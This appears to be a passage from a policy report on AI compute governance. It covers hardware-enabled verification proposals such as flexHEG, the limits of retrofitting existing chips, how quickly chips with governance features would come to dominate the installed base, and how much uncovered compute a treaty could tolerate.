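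Some useful records can be made without restricting the chips. Recent processors contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area that can sign a record of which software and data it loaded. An auditor could compare this record with what a developer declared. Petrie and Aarne note that this method can verify work the developer chose to record, but cannot prevent other work from running unrecorded. The auditor would therefore also need a way to account for all of the developer's chips and all of their working time.

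### The flexHEG proposal

Attached hardware can monitor more than software can and is harder to switch off. The most detailed proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which combines the checking processor and enclosure mentioned in the previous section. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a substitute for an inspector whom all governments would trust. The checking processor, called the guarantee processor, can sign a statement such as "this model took less than a certain amount of computation to train" without revealing anything else about the model.

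When chips exchange results, the same computation can be counted twice. Suppose chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its own result back. If each chip added the incoming total to its own, A would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each guarantee processor keeps a separate count for every chip that contributed. When data arrives, the processor compares the incoming count for each chip with its own and keeps the higher one.

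The guarantee processor must also check that the AI chip is doing the work it reports. It could do this by repeating a small random sample of the chip's calculations. Petrie and Aarne suggest using about 1/192 of a Blackwell chip's computing power for this. If the processor repeated one calculation in 192 and a cheater falsified 1,000 calculations, the chance of missing every false one would be (191/192)^1000, or about 0.5%.

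Petrie and Aarne consider several places for the guarantee processor in an existing machine. A spare slot and the removable module that manages the server are both convenient, but neither is on the main path for data, so an owner could more easily feed the processor false readings. They prefer the network card, which carries the traffic between servers and can encrypt it. Amazon already replaces the standard card in some Nvidia machines with its own. A network card still misses the traffic between chips in the same Nvidia rack, which travels over separate links. It would have to read the chips' memory to cover that traffic.

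The enclosure may be the more awkward part. The full version would erase the chip's secret keys if someone broke in, and could also destroy the chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues expect early versions to rely on locks, seals, simple sensors and cameras. Technicians would also need regular access to replace parts, without getting a chance to tamper. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, it had 466 interruptions in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected ones.

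### How long flexHEG would take

Petrie and Aarne estimate that deployment could happen within 2 to 4 years if integration with current machines is straightforward. If it isn't, the feature would have to wait for chip designers to include it in new chips. They divide the work into four projects:

| Project | Estimated work in person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Guarantee processor | 12–44 |
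| Accurate record of each computation | About 24 |
| Automatic checks on those records | 4–14 or more |

The total effort is roughly 40 to 90 person-years, which is small for the chip industry. The estimated budget is $10 million to $100 million, far less than the cost of designing one leading AI chip.

The main uncertainty is whether the parts will work together at full speed in a real data centre. Petrie and Aarne published their estimate in April 2025, but no project of this kind was active by early 2026 (see the previous section). If one began in January 2027, their range would put deployment between January 2029 and January 2031. By the later date, an integrated feature that designers began in 2027 and finished in three or four years would already be shipping. Even then, the retrofit would have the advantage of also working on chips made before 2031.

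Installing the devices would probably take much less time than developing them. Nvidia's current racks hold four AI chips in each removable tray, so a site with 100,000 chips has 25,000 trays. If each tray took one technician an hour, 50 technicians working eight-hour days could finish in about two months. This assumes that the devices are ready, fit the machines and need no long tests afterwards.

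### Simpler hardware for a treaty

A device with a narrower function could be ready sooner. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (University of Oxford, 2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues propose putting verification hardware into data centre networks. Each device would monitor the traffic passing through it and produce cryptographic commitments, which are short strings that don't reveal the data but can be used later to check that a copy of it is unaltered.

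The checking would happen later, in a neutral data centre that the rival governments had built and secured together. A developer would submit the original data, and the centre's computers would confirm that it matched the commitments and test whether the work had followed the rules. They would release only the result, so neither government would see the other's models.

Harack and colleagues think that companies or governments might design, build and deploy such off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused work. The devices don't need the most advanced manufacturing, so rival governments could make them together in an older factory or test them afterwards. This is much harder with an AI chip, because checking the whole structure of a finished chip destroys it.

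The complete system would take longer. Harack and colleagues say that the cost, difficulty and time of installing the network devices at scale are still uncertain, and they expect that verifying data centres will take a few years of serious effort. Their alternative uses the trusted execution environments in recent chips instead of new network devices. It could start sooner on those chips, but it would still need the neutral data centre.

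Both approaches depend on inspection and constant monitoring of the sites. Inspectors must confirm that data can leave only through the approved device, and this check makes it unnecessary to put a tamper-proof enclosure around every chip. A government that won't admit inspectors could not use either approach to reassure a rival.

### Weak points and the mining limiter

A chip's age limits what can be added to it. The A100 lacks the trusted execution environment that Nvidia introduced with the H100, so software on an A100 cannot give the same proof of what the chip ran. Newer chips will have a similar problem if someone breaks the cryptography built into them. Ansari reports an industry consortium's warning that chips with an outdated cryptographic method in their hardware need replacing, because no update can change that method.

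Physical attack is the other main weakness. An owner may be able to detach an added device from the chip, and a smuggler could divert machines before anyone installs the device. Petrie and Aarne say that Nvidia did not claim its trusted execution environment could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Seals and cameras would help where inspectors can visit, but not if the chip has gone missing.

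Nvidia has already tested how long a quickly introduced restriction lasts. In early 2021, cryptocurrency miners were buying so many graphics cards that gamers struggled to find any. In February, Nvidia launched the GeForce RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected Ethereum mining and roughly halved its speed. The limiter combined software, firmware and checks in the chip. In May, Nvidia extended it to new versions of several other cards.

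Users got round the first version within weeks and had fully defeated the later one by May 2022.

Nvidia put the limiter only on new cards and promised not to slow down cards it had already sold, so this was not a true retrofit. That made its task easier than that of a government that wanted to restrict chips in use. But Nvidia was also selling to millions of anonymous customers, which made its task harder. Data-centre chips have fewer owners and stronger security, and most of those owners depend on Nvidia for support.

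Motive probably matters more than either difference. The limiter cost every miner money, so many skilled people had a reason to attack it, and others could copy any software method that worked. Far fewer people have a reason to break a location check, because it costs an honest owner almost nothing. A licence that stopped valuable work would be much more like the limiter, but an AI chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars and the attacker might be a government.

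### Which aims a retrofit can serve

| Aim | Most suitable retrofit | Likely wait after a decision | Is it enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find diverted chips | Location check | Months to a year | Yes, as a source of leads |
| Check computation that a domestic developer declares | Signed records from existing chips | About a year | Mostly, if auditors can account for all chips |
| Make businesses follow changing rules | Firmware licence | About a year | Only for owners who install it |
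| Verify a treaty while inspectors have access | Attached hardware, seals and cameras | One to four years | Probably |
| Stop a state that has abandoned a treaty | None that is reliable | – | No, this needs an integrated feature |

The waits for domestic records and firmware licences are rough guesses. They include some months after development for testing the update and persuading owners to install it.

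A retrofit works best when the owner has a reason to comply. A cloud company wants future chips, a domestic developer wants to avoid prosecution, and a treaty member wants its rival to keep complying. Even imperfect protection can be useful in these cases, because an owner who defeats it risks being caught.

A state that has decided to leave a treaty could simply disconnect the added devices. A retrofitted enclosure that destroys the chips when tampered with might prevent this in principle, but Petrie and Aarne's plan for existing data centres aims first to make tampering detectable. Keeping control in that situation requires security built into the circuits the chip needs to work, as in Petrie's off-switch design, and an update cannot add this to existing chips.

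## How fast new chips come to dominate the installed base

A feature built into new chips spreads only as those chips outnumber or replace the old ones. At the current rate of growth, new chips would probably provide 80% of the world's AI computing power about two and a half years after their first volume shipments. The wait is short because chipmakers now ship more computing power each year than in all previous years combined. If growth slowed, reaching 80% could take four or five years.

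### Working out coverage from shipments

Suppose that chipmakers shipped 100 units of computing power last year and that shipments have long grown 2.5-fold every year. They shipped 40 units the year before, 16 the year before that, and so on, which adds up to about 167 units. From today, every new chip has a governance feature. Chipmakers ship 250 units in the first year, so the installed base reaches 417 units and coverage is 60%. In the second year they ship another 625 units, and coverage rises to 84%, even though all 167 old units are still running.

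When shipments grow by a steady factor, the whole stock grows by the same factor. In the example it went from 67 units to 167 and then to 417. The old chips' share of the stock therefore shrinks by that factor every year, and coverage is whatever remains:

coverage = 1 − *g*^(−*T*)

Here *g* is the factor by which yearly shipments of computing power grow, and *T* is the number of years since chips with the feature began shipping. The term *g*^(−*T*) is the share of the stock that old chips still provide. To find how long a government must wait for a target share *c*, turn the formula round:

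*T* = log(1 ÷ (1 − *c*)) ÷ log *g*

For a target of 80% and 2.5-fold growth, this is log 5 ÷ log 2.5, or about 1.8 years.

So far, no chip has retired. If every chip leaves service at age *L*, the formula becomes

coverage = (1 − *g*^(−*T*)) ÷ (1 − *g*^(−*L*))

The numerator is the new chips' share of all the computing power ever shipped. The denominator is the share still in service, since chips older than *L* years are no longer in use. The formula holds until *T* reaches *L*, when the last old chip leaves service and coverage reaches 100%.

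With flat shipments, *g* is 1 and both lines come to zero, but coverage is just *T* ÷ *L*. If chips last six years, a sixth of the stock turns over each year, so coverage reaches 80% after 4.8 years.

| Yearly growth factor | Coverage after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Years to 80%, six-year life | Years to 80%, no retirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 70% | 91% | 97% | 1.3 | 1.3 |
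| 2.5 | 60% | 84% | 94% | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 2.0 | 51% | 76% | 89% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1.5 | 37% | 61% | 77% | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| 1.3 | 29% | 51% | 69% | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| 1.0 (flat) | 17% | 33% | 50% | 4.8 | – |

The three coverage columns assume a six-year chip life. Retirement brings the 80% mark forward by only about a week at 2.5-fold growth, but by more than two years at 1.3-fold growth. Coverage rises almost entirely because of growth today, but retirement would become the main driver if growth slowed.

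### How fast the stock is growing

The best data on *g* come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. In October 2026 it found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Growth was roughly sixfold in 2023, when the success of ChatGPT and GPT-4 sharply increased demand for H100s.

Growth appears to have slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may only reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July. Rubin is now selling in volume, so the next estimates should help show whether the slowdown is real.

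Epoch AI earlier estimated faster growth, at 3.3-fold a year since 2022 for the total capacity of all major designers' chips. That period includes the whole of the 2023 rush, so 2.5-fold is a better guide to the next few years. That figure also fits a November 2026 comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which found that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year.

In the same comparison, the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold. H100-equivalents measure a chip's rated peak speed, and newer chips may be better at running agents than that rating suggests. If the whole difference came from the chips rather than better software, new chips would provide 78% of this capacity after one year.

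The database behind these estimates, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, mostly goes back only to 2022, partly because the last two years of shipments would make up a large majority of the stock even if chips lasted forever. This is consistent with the formula, which gives a share of 84% after two years. The underlying sales figures are still uncertain because chip companies rarely disclose exact numbers. In most of the database's 90% confidence intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound.

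Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If that total grew 2.6-fold in 2026, it would reach about 52 million. Sales also grow unevenly. In the third quarter of 2026, shipments of Google's TPU chips doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the industry's sales through 2025.

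### A check against Nvidia's Hopper chips

Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100, shows how well the formula works. The first Hopper chips shipped by October 2022. According to Epoch AI, they provided 33% of the computing power of all Nvidia's AI chips by October 2023 and 77% by October 2024. Nvidia's total computing power had grown about 2.3-fold a year since 2019. At that rate, the formula gives 57% after one year and 81% after two.

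The formula greatly overestimated the first-year share because growth was uneven. The total computing power of Nvidia's chips grew only about 1.7-fold that year and 2.7-fold the next. Even if every chip Nvidia sold from October 2022 had been a Hopper, Hoppers would have made up about 40% of the total after one year and 78% after two. A government could therefore miss an early target by a wide margin and still be nearly on schedule a year later.

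The remaining gap, 7 percentage points in the first year and 1 in the second, came mostly from old models that Nvidia kept selling. The formula assumes that every new chip has the feature from the first day, but real changeovers are gradual. Epoch AI's *Methodology* traces the next one, from Hopper to Blackwell. Blackwell began shipping in late 2024, brought in about a third of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to January 2025, and made up nearly 70% of its computing sales in the following quarter. Google switches production faster, usually moving from one TPU to the next with little overlap.

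A slow changeover delays the point at which most of the installed base has the feature. Suppose the installed base grows 2.5-fold a year and the share of new chips with the feature rises steadily from zero to 100%. The feature then reaches 80% of the installed base in 2.0 years if the changeover lasts six months and 2.3 years if it lasts a year, compared with 1.8 years if the changeover is immediate. A mandate that banned the sale of chips without the feature after a fixed date would limit this delay.

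### From sale to operation

Chips that have been sold may not be running yet. Of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. Epoch AI uses the 16 million figure as its reference case.

There is little evidence on installation times. CoreWeave, a large company that rents out AI chips, said in May 2025 that it needed about three months between receiving hardware and earning money from it. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. The delay from sale to use may be longer, because Nvidia may record a sale before the cloud company has the machines, for example when it sells chips to a firm that builds servers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* allows several months between sale and deployment in its estimates of OpenAI's chip use.

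Because the installed base includes only chips in service, this lag adds directly to diffusion time. If every chip enters service after a lag *d*, coverage of the running chips is 1 − *g*^(−(*T* − *d*)). With a six-month changeover and a lag of three to six months, 80% coverage takes 2.3 to 2.5 years. With a year-long changeover and a six-month lag, it would take 2.8 years, close to the three years in the hypothetical case at the start.

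### Why another estimate is longer

Petrie and Aarne allow 2.7 to 3.9 years for this stage, the second part of their total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Citing Epoch data, they count from the launch of a new generation of chips until the old generation is no longer useful for developing the most advanced AI models. They expect this stage to take longer if growth in computing power slows.

Their range uses a different endpoint from the formula, because an old generation can be enough to train a frontier model even when it provides only a small share of the world's computing power. At 2.5-fold annual growth, coverage would already be 92% after 2.7 years and 97% after 3.9.

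The starting point may also be a mistake. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) describes a March 2025 analysis that measured the time from a chip's release to the publication of the last frontier model trained on it. The median was 3.9 years for designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, with individual designs ranging from 2.3 to 4.5 years. Across all designs, including older ones, the median was 2.7 years. These two medians exactly match the ends of Petrie and Aarne's range.

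If the range comes from those medians, it is measured from the old chip's launch, not its successor's. With two years between generations, as between the A100 and the H100, the old chip would stop mattering for frontier training 0.7 to 1.9 years after the new one arrived. The true figure could be slightly lower, because developers publish a model some time after they finish training it.

| Estimate | Starts from | Ends when | Years |
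|---|---|---|---|
| Formula at 2.5-fold growth | First shipments of new chips | New chips provide 80% of computing power | 1.8 |
| Petrie and Aarne | Launch of the new generation | Old generation is no use for frontier development | 2.7–3.9 |
| Epoch AI, designs since the V100 | Launch of the old chip | Last frontier model trained on it is published | 3.9 |
| Epoch AI, Nvidia's stock | Launch of the old generation | Old generation provides less than half of computing power | About 4 |

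The last row also looks slow because most of its four years pass before a replacement is on sale. Nvidia's Volta generation lost its majority about a year after its successor, Ampere, first shipped, and Ampere lost its majority about 15 months after Hopper first shipped.

Leading developers' fleets can turn over faster than the world's stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI went from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to about 1.74 million at the end of 2025. If all the computing power it added that year had come with a governance feature, 78% of its total would have had the feature by the end of the year. So 2.7 to 3.9 years is a cautious allowance for frontier development at today's growth, though it would become more realistic if growth slowed.

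### How long chips stay in service

A typical Nvidia AI chip probably lasts between three and six years, according to Epoch AI. The exact figure is controversial, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. The effect on coverage depends on growth:

| Yearly growth factor | Years to 80%, three-year life | Years to 80%, six-year life |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.3 | 2.2 | 3.8 |
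| 1.0 (flat) | 2.4 | 4.8 |

Service life is partly the owner's choice. Running an old chip makes sense for as long as it earns more than its electricity, space and maintenance cost. Hourly rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026 because computing power was scarce, which gave owners a reason to keep old chips running.

### What a slump in investment would do

Computing power grows because companies spend more on chips each year and each dollar buys more computing power. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Multiplying 1.7 by 1.3 gives growth of about 2.2-fold a year, a little below the recent pace.

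Growth of 1.3 times a year is a useful second case because it is roughly how fast shipments of computing power would grow if spending stopped rising and chips kept improving. For shipments to stay flat, spending would have to fall by about 23% a year.

Spending can't rise at 70% a year for very long. AI capital spending was on course to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of the world's economic output. Four more years at 70% would bring it to more than $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's output. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. After that, they would have to borrow, use savings or find outside investors. That growth could continue if AI greatly sped up the economy, but a government shouldn't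 count on it.

The growth rate that matters is the one around the time the feature ships. If chipmakers started on an integrated feature now and took three years, the first chips with it would come out at the end of 2029. The effect of a slump would depend on whether it began before or after that date. The table below compares the computing power of the new chips with that of the old chips still in service, assuming that growth was 2.5-fold until the slump and that chips last six years.

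| What happens to shipments | Years to 80% coverage |
|---|---|
| 2.5-fold growth continues | 1.7 |
| Growth drops to 1.3-fold when the new chips first ship | 2.8 |
| Growth dropped to 1.3-fold three years before that | 3.8 |
| Shipments level off when the new chips first ship | 3.8 |
| Shipments levelled off two years before that | 4.8 |
| Shipments halve when the new chips first ship, then stay flat | 5.1 |

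A slump that starts after the new chips arrive does less harm than the long-run formula suggests. Years of rapid growth leave an old stock equal to only about 13 months of current shipments, so new chips soon exceed it even if shipments stay flat. A slump that starts earlier is worse, because chipmakers spend several years adding uncovered chips at a high, steady rate, and those chips make up a much larger share of the stock when the feature arrives.

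A sharp fall in sales would delay coverage even more, because new sales are the main source of covered chips. If shipments halved, about two-fifths of the old computing power would have to retire before coverage reached its target. Owners short of money might also run their old chips for longer. If chips lasted eight years, the last case in the table would take 6.5 years instead of 5.1.

### What a power shortage would do

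A power shortage could slow coverage even if chip sales stayed high. One AI chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and Epoch AI points out that chips sit in warehouses if the grid cannot supply them. The chips left waiting would be the newest ones, which have the feature, so most running chips would still be old. If the lag between sale and operation grew from three months to a year, 80% coverage of running chips would take 2.8 years at 2.5-fold growth, even with an instant changeover.

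A long shortage could also have the opposite effect. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100, which is two generations older. An owner with a fixed electricity supply could therefore gain a lot of computing power by unplugging A100s and installing B200s. If new chips are *r* times as efficient as old ones and receive a share *f* of the power, then

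coverage = *rf* ÷ (*rf* + 1 − *f*)

With *r* at 3, coverage would reach 75% if the new chips got half of the power and 80% if they got 57%. Owners would retire working chips, which would shorten the effective service life.

The gain would be smaller if the old chips were only one generation behind, because the difference in efficiency would be smaller. Owners would also have to pay for new chips, and sometimes for new cooling and racks, and would lose income while replacing the machines. For the first year or two of a shortage, the delay to new chips would therefore probably matter more than the early retirement of old ones.

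## Why covering most compute may not be enough

At today's growth rate, a new feature could reach 80% of the world's AI computing power a little under two years after its first shipments, or in about two and a half years allowing for a gradual changeover and installation. That coverage would catch many smugglers, but a hostile government could still have enough uncovered chips to repeat the largest publicly known training run. Whether 80% is enough depends on whether a government wants to control a share of all computing power, a share of what the leading developers use, or the total amount left uncovered.

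### Three possible targets

Covering a share of the world's computing power is a reasonable target for export enforcement, because enforcers don't need to catch every smuggler. Feldgoise told Tavenner that preventing all smuggling would be impossible, and that the aim is to find and disrupt large smuggling rings. If half the chips in a diverted shipment report locations in the wrong country, investigators have a lead. Covering recent models matters most here, because those are the chips smugglers' customers want.

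A domestic regulator needs to know about the chips used by frontier developers, the companies that train the most advanced models. Epoch AI's median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about 38% of the 16 million that were probably running worldwide. If 80% of the world's AI computing power were covered, 3.2 million H100-equivalents would be uncovered. If these five companies were using all of that uncovered computing power, only 48% of their total would be covered.

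Their coverage would probably be above the world average, because some of them are adding new chips faster than everyone else. At its 2025 pace, OpenAI could pass 75% coverage in one year.

But the list of companies to watch can change quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that had belonged to a competitor, xAI. A regulator that covered only today's frontier developers could miss chips that a new developer rents next year.

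A treaty between rivals needs to cap the number of chips it leaves uncovered. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that the risk comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. If China has 500,000 hidden chips, the millions of covered chips in Texas do little to reassure the United States.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, draw a related distinction between targeted deployment, on chips of particular concern, and comprehensive deployment, on all new data-centre AI chips. Targeted deployment could be enough for export controls or for one country's developers, but Aarne and Petrie expect most policy goals to need some assurance that everyone else is following the rules.

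### The remainder stays while coverage rises

Suppose every AI chip shipped from January 2027 had a governance feature. The world would start with about 50 million H100-equivalents without one. If the total stock grew 2.5-fold a year both before and after that date, and every chip lasted six years, coverage and the uncovered stock would change as follows.

| Years since first shipments | Coverage | Uncovered remainder (million H100-equivalents) |
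|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50 |
| 1 | 60% | 50 |
| 2 | 84% | 49 |
| 3 | 94% | 47 |
| 4 | 98% | 42 |
| 5 | 99% | 30 |
| 6 | 100% | 0 |

Coverage reaches 94% after three years, but nearly all the old chips are still running. New shipments make the old chips a smaller fraction of the total without removing any of them. The number of chips without the features falls only when owners retire old chips or someone retrofits them.

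Most of the fall comes in the last two years because, after years of 2.5-fold growth, about 60% of the old stock is less than a year old. Slower growth in the past would have left an older stock. At 1.3-fold growth, about 31% of the old computing power would retire within three years, compared with 6% at 2.5-fold growth. Fast growth therefore helps coverage but delays the retirement of the remaining old chips.

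Delay is harmful for the same reason. If the first shipments were a year late, chipmakers would add another 75 million uncovered H100-equivalents, and the remainder would start at 125 million instead of 50 million.

The real starting point will be later than January 2027. If design takes three years and growth continues at 2.5-fold a year, the remainder would be about 800 million H100-equivalents in January 2030 and 2 billion a year later. If yearly shipments grew only 1.3-fold from 2027, the remainder would be about 220 million in 2030 and 310 million in 2031. These figures don't subtract retired chips. In a slump, a year's delay would add less to the remainder, but the remainder would still be several times today's stock.

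### What one percent of the stock could do

Small percentages of a stock this large can do a lot of work. Chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so 1% is 200,000. An H100 can perform about 2×10^15 8-bit operations a second (8-bit numbers are a low-precision format that suits AI). Real workloads use only part of that speed, say 30%. A year has about 3.15×10^7 seconds, so 1% of the stock performs

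200,000 × 2×10^15 × 0.3 × 3.15×10^7 ≈ 4×10^27 operations a year

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5×10^26 operations. One percent of the 2025 stock of AI chips could repeat it in seven weeks. Using 16-bit numbers, as many training runs do, would take about twice as long.

Developers have published little about the size of their training runs since Grok 4 came out in July 2025. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that growth continued, the largest runs at the end of 2026 would use around 5×10^27 operations, and 1% of the 2025 chip stock would take a little over a year to complete one.

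This calculation treats the 200,000 H100-equivalents as a single cluster. At 30% use, a cluster of 100,000 would take about three months to repeat Grok 4's training, a cluster of 10,000 more than two and a half years, and a cluster of 1,000 about 26 years. Chips that train a model together must exchange results constantly, which is difficult over ordinary internet connections. Aarne and Petrie think that training a very powerful model across large numbers of home computers will probably never be feasible, though they are less sure about training across several data centres. Small groups of chips can still run or modify an existing model.

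Someone would also have to get hold of the chips. A government could order companies on its territory to hand theirs over, but a start-up with smuggled chips has no such power. The largest pool that one party could assemble in secret is what matters for a treaty.

The same arithmetic, run backwards, gives a cap on that pool:

largest acceptable pool = operations to prevent ÷ (operations per second × use × seconds available)

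A party with about 26,000 H100-equivalents of uncovered chips could secretly match Grok 4's training run within a year. That is 0.05% of the roughly 52 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers will have sold by the end of 2026. If one government could gather all the uncovered chips, coverage would have to reach 99.95% to prevent this. Building governance features only into new chips would not achieve that until almost all the old ones had retired.

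The cap would probably also have to fall over time. According to research cited in the draft treaty, the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen by about two-thirds each year. At that rate, a cap of 26,000 would have to drop to about 9,000 after one year and 3,000 after two to keep the same model out of reach. The draft would therefore ban some AI research as well as large training runs.

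Aarne and Petrie are less worried about this. Better algorithms also help whoever has the most computing power, so the strongest models would still come from monitored data centres, and their owners could use them to build defences. They conclude that governing the most capable models at any given time will probably be enough, without holding the rest of the world below a fixed level of ability.

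How much the uncovered compute matters depends largely on whether stronger AI can reliably defend against weaker AI. If it can, covering a high share of compute is close to sufficient. This argument is weaker for biological weapons, where attack may be much easier than defence, and for AI systems that their own developers can't control. In those cases, a hidden cluster is just as dangerous even if much larger monitored clusters exist elsewhere.

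### What a US mandate would miss

A US mandate could reach most new AI chips, because American companies design most of them. Its main gap is China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs and production data to estimate that, since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts what Chinese companies own and puts their share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. The ownership figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference.

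For a rule about new chips, production matters more than ownership. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Leaving Huawei out would therefore reduce coverage only slightly, but its chips alone could exceed the cap calculated above. If Nvidia sold 20 million H100-equivalents in a year, 4% of that would be 800,000, or about 30 times the cap.

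Huawei has already put many of its chips in one place. Its data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. If Colossus 2 has the 1.1 million H100-equivalents planned for July 2026, Horinger has nearly 80,000. At its rated speed, Horinger could repeat Grok 4's training in about four months, although Huawei's chips may be slower in practice.

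Google's and Amazon's own chips are within reach of American law, but a carelessly written mandate could still miss them. Google's TPUs amounted to almost 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, about a fifth of the world total. Amazon's campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had about 500,000 H100-equivalents in Amazon's Trainium2 chips. The two companies install many of their chips in their own data centres and rent out access to them. A mandate would cover those chips if it applied to manufacture or operation, but not if it applied only to sales or exports.

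Smuggled chips are the hardest existing chips to reach, because their owners are unlikely to install a retrofit or report to a registry. The figure of more than 450,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 is close to the median estimate of 466,000 in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Many were recent models, so together they have the computing power of about 660,000 H100s, roughly 3% of the world's total and a third of China's.

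Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that prosecutors or journalists said had left legal channels, almost nine-tenths of which came from two alleged schemes. Epoch lowered this figure to account for allegations that might be false, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, assuming that about a quarter of smuggling is detected. This gave a median of 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China by the amount each handled, which gave 700,000.

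The combined estimate has a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the low end, investigators would already know about most of the smuggling, and at the high end, smugglers would have supplied most of China's AI computing power. Customs data offer some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

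An integrated feature would help against future smuggling, because smuggled chips would still have it. It would do nothing about the chips already in China. Many of these are probably in small groups, since some dealers described orders of 200 or 300 at a time, but a government could collect them.

These figures count only data-centre chips and leave out consumer graphics cards. Nvidia's best gaming cards are not dramatically weaker than its data-centre chips for AI work. Aarne and Petrie still think a treaty could exempt consumer cards, because they doubt that enough exist to build a competitive cluster and expect intelligence agencies to notice anyone buying them in bulk. Recalling cards from millions of homes would also be impractical. Criminals could still use a few cards to run or adapt a model, so an exemption depends on keeping the most dangerous models from leaking.

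### Why concentration helps

A few companies own most of the remainder. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held about 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had about a quarter.

| Owner at the end of 2025 | Million H100-equivalents | How a government could reach the chips |
|---|---|---|
| Five largest US cloud and internet companies | About 14 | Agreements or orders covering five companies |
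| Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | About 1 | A treaty with China |
| Everyone else | About 5 | Registration, sales records and inspections |

The smuggled chips are somewhere in these totals under the names of their original buyers, probably mostly in the last row.

If the five American companies retrofitted all their chips, a remainder of 50 million would fall to about 15 million. Waiting for new chips would take at least five years to achieve the same reduction, at the growth and service life assumed above. The retrofit would be especially useful to a domestic regulator, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips from these companies and a few other cloud providers.

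Large sites make inspection easier too. Ten of the largest data centres that Epoch AI tracks held about 2.6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly a sixth of the AI computing power then running worldwide. The size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, faster than the world's stock has grown. A treaty body could therefore cover a lot of computing power with a few teams of inspectors, starting with the sites best able to train a frontier model.

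For the rest, Aarne and Petrie propose a census based on chipmakers' sales records and any existing government registers, followed by a recall of some chips for retrofitting. They expect very high coverage to be fairly easy and perfect coverage to be very hard, because a government could pressure companies to falsify their records. They hope to reduce the missing compute to an amount comparable to other minor sources, such as consumer cards. Whether that would satisfy a rival state depends on how much of the missing compute could end up in one place.

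### How a draft treaty treats existing chips

The most detailed plan for existing chips is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require every group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few individuals.

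Large data centres could stay where they are, under their present owners. Owners of clusters below 1,000 H100-equivalents would generally have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would update its register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working until inspectors certified their destruction, so that owners could not hide working chips by reporting them as scrap.

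The draft also includes a schedule for finding the chips, with the largest clusters first. It assumes that chips run at half their peak speed.

| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach the banned 10^24 operations | Monitoring begins by |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

Each deadline is close to the time a cluster of that size would need to break the rule. The schedule gives the smallest clusters two years, rather than the 120 days in the treaty text. Governments would still register most computing power almost at once, because most chips are in large clusters.

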